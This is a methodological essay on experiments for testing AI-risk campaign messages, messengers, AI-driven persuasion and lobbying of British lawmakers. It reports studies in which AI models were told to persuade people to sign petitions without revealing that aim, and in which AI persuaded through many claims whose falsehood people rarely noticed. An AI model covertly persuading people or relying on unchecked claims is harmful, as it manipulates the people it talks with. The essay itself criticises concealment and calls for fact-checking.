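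In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and two co-authors reached a less favourable conclusion. They reviewed only studies that varied both the threat and people's sense that they could respond, and concluded that threats change behaviour only when that sense is strong. Both reviews imply that a warning should include something useful people can do. Most of the research concerns health, where people can often protect themselves, for example by quitting smoking. The results may be too optimistic for AI, since nobody can protect themselves from extinction by acting alone.

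Extinction messages may do badly simply because they often give people nothing to do. A message about a data centre, by contrast, can end with the date of a planning meeting. A fair comparison would give both messages an equally concrete request, such as writing to a named representative about a specific bill. If the extinction message still did worse, its subject would be a more likely reason than the lack of a next step.

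The second explanation, misjudged growth, has better support. If something doubles every six months, it will be 64 times as large after three years. Someone who expects it to keep growing by the same amount every six months will predict that it will be only 7 times as large. In 2020 Joris Lammers and two co-authors found that Americans made this kind of mistake about the spread of COVID-19, and that correcting it increased support for social distancing. Campaigners could try the same correction with AI. But AI risk doesn't follow from growth as directly as infections do, since a sceptic can accept that AI is improving exponentially and still expect people to control it.

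The third explanation, that extinction has no connection to people's own lives, is partly right. The study of AI stories suggests that one identifiable victim makes a danger more compelling than a large number of anonymous ones. But the most compelling story in the study was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. So readers can care about the victim of a danger that hasn't happened yet, and extinction messages may need better stories rather than a different subject.

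People can also worry about AI without feeling personally threatened. In Clearer Thinking's October 2025 survey of American adults, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. Perhaps a personal threat matters more for action than for worry, but these figures can't show that.

Another, simpler explanation is that many people think extinction is unlikely or less urgent than other problems. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the extinction statement, these were the two most common kinds of answer. Someone who thinks climate change matters more could ignore a message about AI for that reason alone, without any defence against thoughts of death. They may also respond well to a message about data centres because it is partly about climate change.

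### Worry, action and support for a policy

Campaigners often use surveys of concern to decide which harm to talk about. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., reports a Clearer Thinking survey in which 403 Americans rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). They saw the concerns one at a time in random order. The top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Job losses came 4th, superintelligence 13th and relationships with AI 15th. AI suffering came last and was the only concern with an average rating below 2.

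Apart from AI suffering, all the concerns below the top three had similar scores, so superintelligence, which was described as a possible end to all life on Earth, was not far behind jobs. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence against extinction messages than it may seem. Reading a description of every concern did not raise participants' general level of concern about AI, so a campaign can't assume that explaining more dangers will make people more worried overall.

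The harms that worry people most are also not necessarily the ones that move them most. Jobs ranked near the top of Clearer Thinking's American list, and Social Change Lab says they are the harm people mention most often without prompting. But in Social Change Lab's British trial, the argument about jobs scored little more than half as much as the one about the environment. Superintelligence worried Americans slightly more than relationships did, but in Britain the argument about relationships scored far higher than the one about extinction. These comparisons are only suggestive because the countries and wordings differ. Clearer Thinking's list also left out the environment, so it could not have been used to predict that the environment would score highest in the trial.

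Even rankings of concern differ between surveys. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, the most common concern was that AI would replace human relationships, followed by job losses. Clearer Thinking's participants ranked relationships almost last. "AI replacing human relationships" may sound like a threat to everyone's social life, while "AI relationships" may sound like a problem for a few people with chatbot partners. A campaign that chose its subject from either list would be relying partly on how the survey worded its options.

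People's worry and action can differ for good reasons. Someone who is very worried about misinformation may not know what to sign, while someone who is only mildly worried about a data centre may act because they live next to the proposed site.

Much of the disagreement about extinction messages comes from looking at different outcomes.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Concern about catastrophe | Headlines about catastrophe increased it (Hoes and Gilardi) |
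| Which message people find most compelling | Jobs and children did best, extinction worst (Seismic Foundation) |
| Willingness to act on AI | The environment did best, extinction worst (Social Change Lab) |
| Support for policies aimed at catastrophe | Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of message |

An organisation that wants more people at protests against AI companies should give most weight to the third row. One that wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced systems needs the fourth, and the other three are poor substitutes for it. For example, a message about water could bring ten thousand people to protests without persuading any of them to support a halt, while a message about extinction could persuade a thousand people to support one but bring only fifty of them to protests.

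### An experiment on carry-over

The dispute turns largely on *carry-over*, meaning how far a message about nearer harms increases support for policies aimed at catastrophe. It can be written as a ratio:

carry-over = effect of the nearer-harms message on support for the policy / effect of the extinction message on support for the same policy

Suppose an extinction message raises support for the policy by 3 points. If a message about data centres also raises it by 3 points, carry-over is 1, and the campaign can use whichever message is easier to spread. If the data centre message raises it by only 1 point, carry-over is a third, and the message has to reach three times as many people to have the same total effect. Carry-over can be negative if the data centre message lowers support, for example because people decide that water use is the real problem and that talk of catastrophe is a distraction.

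A researcher could compare messages about extinction and nearer harms using four groups. One would read about nearer harms, one about extinction, one about nearer harms followed by extinction, and one about something unrelated to AI. The texts should be equally long and end with the same request, and each kind of message needs several versions. The combined message matters because many campaigners want to start with present problems and then move on to catastrophe, as Engagious did in its dial tests.

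The main outcome would be support for the model questionnaire's safety law, which makes companies wait for inspectors' approval. That question doesn't mention extinction, so it doesn't favour people who read the extinction message. A second question, about limits on building data centres, would test whether the nearer-harms message works on its own subject. If that message changes neither answer, it is probably weak, and the test would provide little evidence about carry-over.

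The researcher needs to distinguish an effect of 3 points from one of 1.5. Even with a good baseline question, that takes 6,280 people per group, or 25,120 in total, and costs about $62,800. Few campaign organizations could pay for this alone, but both sides of the dispute have a reason to share the cost. They should agree beforehand on what would count as failure. For example, carry-over could count as too low if the data rule out an effect at least half as large as that of the extinction message.

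A second stage could test how firmly people hold their new views. A week later, a random half of each group would read that data centres must now recycle their water and pay for their own power, while the other half would read unrelated news. Everyone would then answer the safety-law question again. If the news removes the effect of the nearer-harms message but not that of the extinction message, the nearer-harms message won support that a company can end with small concessions. If support holds up equally well in both message groups, the people who would lead with nearer harms have a strong case.

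Some advocates of focusing on nearer harms hope that people who join a local campaign will later become interested in catastrophic AI risk. A survey can't show whether this happens, but a field experiment could. Campaigners could invite a random half of the people on a large mailing list to join a campaign against a data centre, then six months later ask everyone on the list to write to a representative in favour of an AI safety law. If 1% of the uninvited half and 1.2% of the invited half write, each half needs about 43,000 people to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The analysis has to include everyone who was invited to join the campaign, even those who ignored the invitation.

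## Messengers, formats and conversations

After choosing an argument, a campaign still has to choose a messenger and a format. The same warning could come from a scientist, a worried parent or a former employee of an AI company, in an article, a film or a conversation. Comparing finished materials rarely shows which of these choices mattered, because different messengers usually make different arguments.

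*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed AI experts, each of whom read one of four texts, picked at random. One was by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook. Another, by Bill Joy, was mostly about other technologies, and a third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. A magazine article that avoided existential risk served as the baseline. If one text moved the experts more than another, the reason could be the author's reputation, the argument or the style. The dial tests had the same weakness, because the revised script both dropped the company heads and added the Hugging Face story.

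### Crossing speakers and messages

The solution is a *crossed design*, in which the researcher randomises the speaker and the message separately, so that every message appears with every speaker. Suppose a scientist and a parent each record two scripts, and the four videos raise support for a law by these (invented) numbers of points:

| | Scientist | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction script | 5 | 1 |
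| Jobs script | 3 | 3 |

speaker effect = [(5 − 1) + (3 − 3)] / 2 = 2 points

interaction = (5 − 1) − (3 − 3) = 4 points

On average, the scientist is 2 points more persuasive than the parent, and the two scripts do equally well. But these averages are misleading because there is an *interaction*, meaning that the speaker's advantage depends on the script. Using the scientist instead of the parent makes the extinction script much more persuasive but makes no difference to the jobs script. A campaign that had tested only the scientist on extinction and the parent on jobs would have seen a 2-point gap and been unable to explain it.

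With a good baseline question, a study of 3,140 people (785 per video) has an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between the speakers, and the same chance of detecting one between the scripts. Detecting a 3-point interaction between speaker and script takes four times as many people, or 12,560, as with differences between subgroups.

Testing messengers takes more than one scientist and one parent, for the same reason that testing an argument takes more than one text. With only one of each, a difference in results may come from something like the scientist's nicer voice. Some scripts also can't be given to every speaker. Only a former employee can say "I quit because of what I saw", so the campaign has to test that speaker and script as one combination.

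### Scientists, journalists and energy use

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the message and its stated source in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. One text explained how AI could cut energy use and emissions in buildings. The other warned that AI's electricity demand could rival that of entire nations. Half the readers of each text were told that the figures came from scientific research, and the other half that they came from a news article. A control group read nothing.

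Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points with the scientific source and 20.7 with the news source, while the negative text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The text's content had a large effect on ratings, while its source had almost none. The source significantly affected only one outcome, preference for AI-enabled fridges. With about 14 outcomes and two texts, one such result would be expected by chance alone.

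The null result is weaker for policy support. The published effects imply that, for both texts, the scientific source raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by about 4 points more than the news source, with a range of roughly −1 to +8 points. The scale is 200 points wide, so the difference could be as large as 4 points on a 0–100 scale, which would be more than enough to matter to a campaign.

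The change of source was also slight, since the two versions of each text differed only in the link and a few words, such as "scientific study" and "news article". The experiment therefore shows that attributing figures to a scientist adds little, but it doesn't show that it makes no difference who appears on the screen. However, Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on home heating in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness also made no difference.

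The negative text also lowered people's ratings of AI's impact on humanity, a subject it never mentioned, by 10.5 points on the 200-point scale. A message about one nearer harm can therefore worsen people's view of AI in general. This hints that its effect carries over to other AI topics, though the researchers did not ask about laws aimed at catastrophe. The positive text had no such effect, but the two texts are not direct opposites, because the positive one was about buildings and the negative one was about AI more broadly.

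### Telling people that experts agree

Climate campaigners often tell people how many scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The theory behind this is the *gateway belief model*, in which learning of a consensus first corrects people's idea of what experts think, and then changes their own beliefs and their support for action.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments that applied the model to AI. Consensus messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness of it, but only indirectly. They raised perceived agreement among scientists, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope. This indirect effect is weaker evidence than a direct one because the researchers randomised the message, not the perceived agreement. People who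 readily accept that scientists agree may be hopeful about science anyway.

The experiments concern support for beneficial AI, not belief in catastrophe. A warning would have to work through worry instead of hope, and climate research gives little reason to expect a large effect. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with 10,527 participants, found that a consensus message improved people's knowledge of what scientists think by 0.47 standard deviations, but raised their own climate beliefs by at most 0.10 and worry by about 0.05. It had no direct effect on support for public action. Chinn and Hart (2021), in *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes*, tested whether asking people their views beforehand influences the results, and concluded that the total effects on key attitudes were probably an artefact of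 the study design.

AI campaigners also can't rely on experts as much as climate campaigners can. *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts* reports the finding in its title. And AI researchers do not agree that catastrophe is likely, so campaigners can truthfully say only that many researchers take the possibility seriously. The argument from expert opinion came last in the AI Impacts survey, perhaps because the probability it gave was lower than many readers' own estimates.

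### Telling people that AI wrote the message

In the labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, with 1,601 Americans, support for the policies rose by almost 10 points after people read a message. It made no significant difference whether the label named an AI model, a human expert or nobody. The AI label and no label differed by only 0.1 points, with a range from −1.7 to +2.0. This gives campaigns that draft their texts with AI little reason to worry that readers will discount them if they find out.

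Other research finds small effects in both directions. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes a study by Louise Lu and two co-authors in which people were more willing to listen to arguments against their own views when they believed AI had written the arguments. The participants considered AI better informed and less intent on persuading them. However, people can be open to an argument without accepting it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that people rated labelled content as less accurate, but that the labels had limited effects beyond that.

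An AI-written warning about AI could be a special case. Some readers might find it hypocritical, and others might find it unusually credible, like a confession. A researcher could test this by varying both whether a text is labeled as AI-written and whether it is about AI risk or another subject, such as pandemics. If the label matters only for the texts about AI, the results will show an interaction between label and subject.

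### Stories, pictures, films and books

Researchers can test formats in the same way, by presenting the same content in each one. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues wrote two versions of a story about each of several dangers, including deepfakes, biased facial recognition and AI-designed chemical weapons. One version followed a single victim and the other gave statistics. Among 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, the stories about a victim raised concern significantly more than the statistics did. Because every danger appeared in both forms, the difference can't be due to some dangers being scarier than others.

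One commenter on the post doubted that this applies to extinction, because making such scenarios very specific seemed to backfire. This is plausible, since a reader who spots one unlikely step in a detailed takeover story may reject the whole story, whereas few readers doubt that deepfakes exist. Researchers could test this by writing a specific and a vague version of the same takeover scenario and asking readers how likely they find it.

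In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested texts that presented AI as either social progress or a Pandora's box. They combined the texts with pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs, or with no picture. The progress text produced more support for AI than the Pandora's box text. The pictures had no effect by themselves, but they changed the texts' effects, so a campaign should test a picture with the text it will accompany.

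Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of a film, online video or book about AI catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists films on other subjects that it credits with raising salience and mobilising the public, including *The Day After* on nuclear war and *An Inconvenient Truth* on climate change. For AI films and books, campaigners can cite view counts, sales and letters from readers who changed their minds. But view counts only measure reach, and readers who weren't persuaded seldom write letters. The closest to a test of a book is a before-and-after survey by Kestin and Soares, but their audience heard a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* instead of reading it.

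Books are harder to test than videos, which panels can pay people to watch. A publisher could offer free copies, send them immediately to a random half of the people who ask, survey everyone three months later, and then send copies to the rest. If 40% of the first half finish the book and it changes their support for a law by 5 points, the average effect across that half is 2 points. Detecting that effect takes about 3,500 people in each half, even with a good baseline question. The result would apply to people who want a free book about AI, who are roughly the book's usual audience.

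### Conversations that end in a signature

In a conversation, unlike in a film or an article, the speaker can answer the listener's own objections. Researchers can now use AI models to test thousands of conversations at once.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had models try to talk British adults into signing real petitions. The first experiment had 8,000 participants and the second 9,950. The procedure went as follows:

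1. Participants said how far they supported a petition and the organisation behind it. The software assigned each person one of eight petitions per experiment, on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and, in the first experiment, nuclear war.
2. Most then chatted with an AI model that had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A control group chatted with a model about something neutral, such as recycling.
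3. Everyone could then sign. Signing meant entering a name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.
4. The researchers explained the study's purpose afterwards.

The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Those are very large effects for something that requires more of people than ticking a box, although the participants were paid for their attention. Effects of this size also make it practical to measure real actions, because a test needs at most about 240 people per group to detect a rise of 12.8 points, whereas detecting the small effects expected from a single message can require tens of thousands.

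Attitude change did not predict signing. Across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These are too few data points to show that the two effects are unrelated, since even the first result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.5.

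The results for particular strategies are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the model to provide facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount in both cases (12 and 13 points). In the second, the factual strategy improved attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

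This seems inconsistent with the review of 317 studies, in which messages mostly ranked the same whether judged by their effects on attitudes or on behaviour. One possible reason is that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. Most Americans already favour rules for AI, so a campaign seeking letters to Congress may gain more from helping supporters act than from giving them further reasons to worry.

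### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared how well AI and skilled people persuade others. They ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy question by text with an AI model or a person, without knowing which. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

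| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policy questions, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

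Speed seems to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. People could hardly tell when claims were false. Their feeling that the partner had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of false claims.

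In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants in the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

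The persuaders were strangers and communicated only in writing, so these results do not show that an AI would be more persuasive than a friend talking in person. The human persuaders also had to type every word, whereas a campaign volunteer could paste in a prepared answer. A group that trains volunteers could compare trained and untrained volunteers in both text and telephone conversations.

### Testing a conversation about AI risk

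The best model for such a test comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, had AI models argue against it, and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. In their second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic, so the back-and-forth added little to the tailored message. In their first, belief fell by 10.9 points after a normal conversation but only 3.8 when the model had to persuade without facts or reasoning.

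A test about AI risk could use the same three groups: a conversation, a tailored message and an unrelated chat. If the tailored message works nearly as well as the conversation, the campaign can put good answers to common objections on its website instead of running a chatbot. The effects may be smaller than they were for conspiracy theories, because plenty of evidence contradicts most popular conspiracy theories, while the case for AI catastrophe depends on forecasts that experts dispute.

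The test should also include AI models that argue the other side. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can persuade people both to adopt and to reject conspiracy theories. Suppose a model raises support for an AI safety law by 8 points when arguing for it and lowers support by 8 when arguing against it. This result would mainly show that the model is persuasive. If it lowered support by only 2 points, the case for the law would have an advantage in debate.

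Because people didn't notice false claims, somebody has to check for them. The campaign can extract every factual claim from a sample of conversations, verify each one and report the share that is false, alongside the true-or-false questions from the model questionnaire. If a model persuades people by exaggerating what happened at Hugging Face, its instructions need changing before anyone uses it outside the test. Participants who heard false claims should get corrections at the end.

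Participants should also know from the start that they are talking to an AI and what the conversation is meant to achieve. The petition experiments concealed the persuasive aim. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent and explained the purpose afterwards, but a public campaign has no debriefing. Concealment would be especially damaging for a group that warns about manipulative AI.

Telling people that an AI aims to persuade them may make it less persuasive. When Costello and colleagues did this, belief still fell by 9.1 points. That was an estimated 1.8 points less than without the disclosure, but the loss could be as large as 6 points or zero. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments that randomly showed some people a warning before the conversation and, as its title indicates, found that this gave some protection.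 A campaign can measure the loss in a paid test by telling all participants that they are talking to an AI that will argue for a position, and randomising how much detail they get about its aim and who pays for it.

Finally, the test needs a follow-up after several months, with a large sample. If a 10-point effect fades as much as the AI's effect on policy opinions did, only about 1.5 points will remain.

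## Reaching AI researchers and lawmakers

Online panels can supply thousands of members of the public for a test, but some audiences are too small to provide a sample that large. The UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have roughly 1,700 members in total. If a campaign sent a message to half of them and every member then answered a yes-or-no question, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 7 percentage points. Most lawmakers would not answer, so a real test could reliably detect only larger effects.

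Averages are also less useful when some people have much more power than others. A campaign that convinces only the minister in charge of AI may change the law while barely changing the average opinion in parliament. Members of small audiences also talk to one another, so a message sent to one of them can reach the control group. They often know who is studying them and what that person believes.

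### Whether familiarity makes AI researchers worry

AI researchers outnumber lawmakers, but few answer surveys. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About 10% responded, and the sample was 111 people. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how familiar they were with four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and how much they agreed with nine statements.

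Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Many did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

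The people least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. One of the concepts was *scalable oversight*, or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, and communicators should start by explaining the concepts.

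However, this link doesn't show that teaching people the concepts would make them more concerned. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary than people who find the idea silly. The safety researchers in the sample probably chose their work partly because they were worried, and then learned the terms on the job. Although they were only 9% of the sample, they disagreed so strongly with the statement about turning AI off that they could account for much of the link. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else (an assumed figure), they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15 between familiarity and agreement. That is about half the observed correlation of −0.30, which was the strongest in the survey.

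Even that correlation is weak, since familiarity accounts for 9% of the variation in answers. Familiarity had almost no correlation with agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The survey also included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four texts. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the effects were not significant. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text. Even with a good baseline question, the effects of two texts would have had to differ by about 0.6 points on the five-point scale for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is therefore poor evidence that experts resist persuasion, and the ten self-described experts at the Harvard talk add little further evidence.

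A researcher would have to randomise teaching to find out whether it raises concern. Volunteers could answer questions about their familiarity with AI safety concepts and their concern, and then a random half would attend a two-hour tutorial on those concepts. The other half would attend a tutorial on Markov random fields, a machine learning topic that 41% of Field's respondents hardly knew, and get the safety tutorial later. Everyone would answer the questions again after three months. If the safety tutorial made people more familiar with the concepts but no more concerned, campaigners should stop expecting knowledge to raise concern. The tutorial should include the best objections to the concepts, since a one-sided tutorial would test advocacy as much as teaching.

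With a good baseline question, detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 63 people per group. Because colleagues talk, it is better to assign whole laboratories than individuals. This multiplies the required sample by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of participants per laboratory and ρ is the correlation between colleagues' answers. With five people per laboratory and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so each group needs 88 people. At Field's response rate, that means inviting about 1,760.

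### What AI researchers like to read

Field's survey also cites an earlier finding that machine learning researchers prefer technical material written by their peers. It mentions this alongside a set of about 100 interviews, but the finding comes from a pilot study with 28 people, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). Gates and Burns asked researchers with papers at leading conferences how much they liked and agreed with several introductions to AI safety, and how informative they found them. A blog series by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which are popular among people who already worry about AI, did worst. Respondents criticised philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk, and wanted empirical evidence.

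Like the public's ratings of messages, these preferences don't show what changes minds. One commenter noted that Steinhardt's series barely mentions the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. Another pointed out that an article with nothing about AI risk could have won. The researchers may have preferred the text that challenged them least.

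The pilot also can't separate the author's effect from the content's. A commenter suggested keeping the texts and swapping the authors' names, which would be a crossed design. A talk by Vael Gates, who is not an AI researcher, tied for second place, which suggests that an author doesn't have to be a peer. But Gates was running the survey, and respondents could easily have worked that out. At least one respondent had discussed the survey with others at NeurIPS, so the 28 answers may not have been fully independent.

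Conversations may have more effect than reading, but the evidence for this is also weak. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports on one-to-one interviews that Gates held in early 2022. Five to six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work. The study had no control group, and people are bad at reporting their own changes of mind.

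In a small audience, though, researchers can check individual cases. The 15% who said they had done something are about 14 people, since 95% of the participants replied when contacted again. Researchers could ask each of them what they did and compare the answers with their publications and grant applications from before and after the interview. Confirming that three of them had changed their research topic would be better evidence than 14 people saying they had done something.

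### How ControlAI counts its results

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, by which it means AI systems powerful enough to outcompete humanity and beyond anyone's control. Since late 2024, its staff have briefed British lawmakers individually and asked them to sign a statement. ControlAI says on its website that over 100 British lawmakers support the campaign, and its *2025 Impact report* gives the number as more than 110. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, with 93 in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The post's two authors declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a group that works with ControlAI.

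ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which the lawmakers signed, is milder than the campaign's goal. It mentions extinction only by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk a global priority, which a signatory can accept without sharing their fear. It also says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation, but it doesn't ask for a ban. The letter described by Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* is a better measure of support for a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back a bill prohibiting superintelligence, but the government said this was not the right approach.

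ControlAI also reports what share of the lawmakers it briefs become supporters. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI policy adviser García Martínez, gives the figure as one in three in May 2025. A year later it was 48.5%. The later figure sensibly leaves out lawmakers who already supported the campaign before the meeting. But lawmakers who accept a 45-minute briefing on AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation, and García Martínez at first sought out lawmakers interested in the subject. The rate may also have risen because AI was in the news more.

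The briefings don't account for all the signatures either. If each of the roughly 160 meetings was with a different lawmaker who had not yet signed, a 48.5% success rate would give about 78 supporters, leaving 47 who signed in some other way. Emails from constituents alone produced an estimated 5 to 10, and ControlAI credits messages from the public with part of its success.

The hardest question is what each supporter would have done anyway. Nobody would have signed this particular statement without ControlAI, but some would have called for binding regulation. The supporters include a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, who presumably had views on the subject before any briefing. An evaluator could estimate for each supporter i the probability qᵢ that they would have taken a similar public position by now without the campaign. The number of supporters gained is then

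Σ (1 − qᵢ)

Suppose (with invented probabilities) that 30 of the 125 lawmakers had an 80% chance of becoming supporters without the campaign and the other 95 had a 30% chance. The campaign's expected gain would be 6 + 66.5, or about 73 supporters. People outside the campaign should set the probabilities, using what each lawmaker said about AI before the first contact.

lgonza acknowledges this problem, but argues that ControlAI must have been the major contributor because lawmakers have spoken out about extinction in such numbers only in Britain. This is reasonable evidence that the campaign did something, though Britain had also hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2023.

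The post's comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns is less convincing. By its count, ControlAI recruited about 94 lawmakers a year, slightly more than the 87 recruited by the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union. But all 87 were MPs, while ControlAI's total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. ControlAI recruited about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year, the same rate as the climate campaign Zero Hour, which recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years. In ControlAI's favour, its subject was much newer to lawmakers than climate change or EU membership.

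Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, goes too far in saying that the group has "proven" that its approach works. ControlAI has clearly influenced the wording of proposals. In March 2026 a group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let the government shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Hugging Face incident can't explain the amendment, because it happened four months later. ControlAI also drafted the bill to ban superintelligence that the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). By then lawmakers had other reasons to act. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writes that an Anthropic engineer's resignation alerted lawmakers around the world to the danger.

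Neither proposal had government support. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government rejected an emergency "kill switch". It describes the bill as unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

### Contacting offices in a random order

A campaign that can't brief everyone at once can contact offices in random order. Suppose it has 600 MPs left to approach. It shuffles the list, contacts the first 300 in the autumn and leaves the rest until spring. Just before the second wave, it compares the two halves, keeping every MP in the first half in the comparison, even those who declined a briefing.

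If a campaign contacts half of a group of 600 MPs and leaves the other half as a comparison, its effect has to be measured by something both halves had the chance to do. Counting signatures on the campaign's own statement would guarantee a positive result, because nobody asked the second half to sign. A university could instead write to all 600 and ask whether they support a particular law, without mentioning the campaign.

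This test can confirm an effect as large as the one ControlAI reports. If 30% of the MPs contacted accept a briefing and half of those become supporters, contact raises support by 15 points. If support were 20% in the contacted half and 5% in the other, the difference would be almost six standard errors, assuming that everyone answers. But if only one in ten of those briefed became a supporter, support would rise by 3 points, and the test would need about 1,060 MPs in each half, while the House of Commons has only 650 members.

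Conversations between MPs make the measured effect of contact smaller. If contact raises support by 15 points among the MPs contacted, and their conversations with colleagues raise it by 5 among the rest, the measured difference is only 10. To estimate this spillover, the campaign can divide MPs into groups that talk mostly among themselves, such as party colleagues from the same region. It then contacts half the members of some groups and nobody in the others, and compares support among the uncontacted members of the first groups with support in the second.

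Another difficulty is that García Martínez tries to end each briefing by asking who else might be interested, which is good campaigning but breaks the random order. The campaign can save introductions to MPs in the second half until spring. If it briefs one of these MPs early anyway, that MP still counts as part of the second half.

### Comparing speeches before and after a briefing

Lawmakers leave a public record of what they say. In Britain, Hansard, the official report of Parliament, makes every contribution searchable by speaker and keyword. A campaign can use Hansard to check whether lawmakers talk about AI differently after a briefing, even if the briefings began years ago with no plan to evaluate them.

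The evaluator collects each lawmaker's speeches and written questions from the year before and the year after the briefing. Two people then sort them into categories, such as AI in general, present harms, loss of control and calls for binding law. They should not know who had a briefing or when. It isn't enough for them to agree often, because most speeches don't mention AI at all. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

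κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

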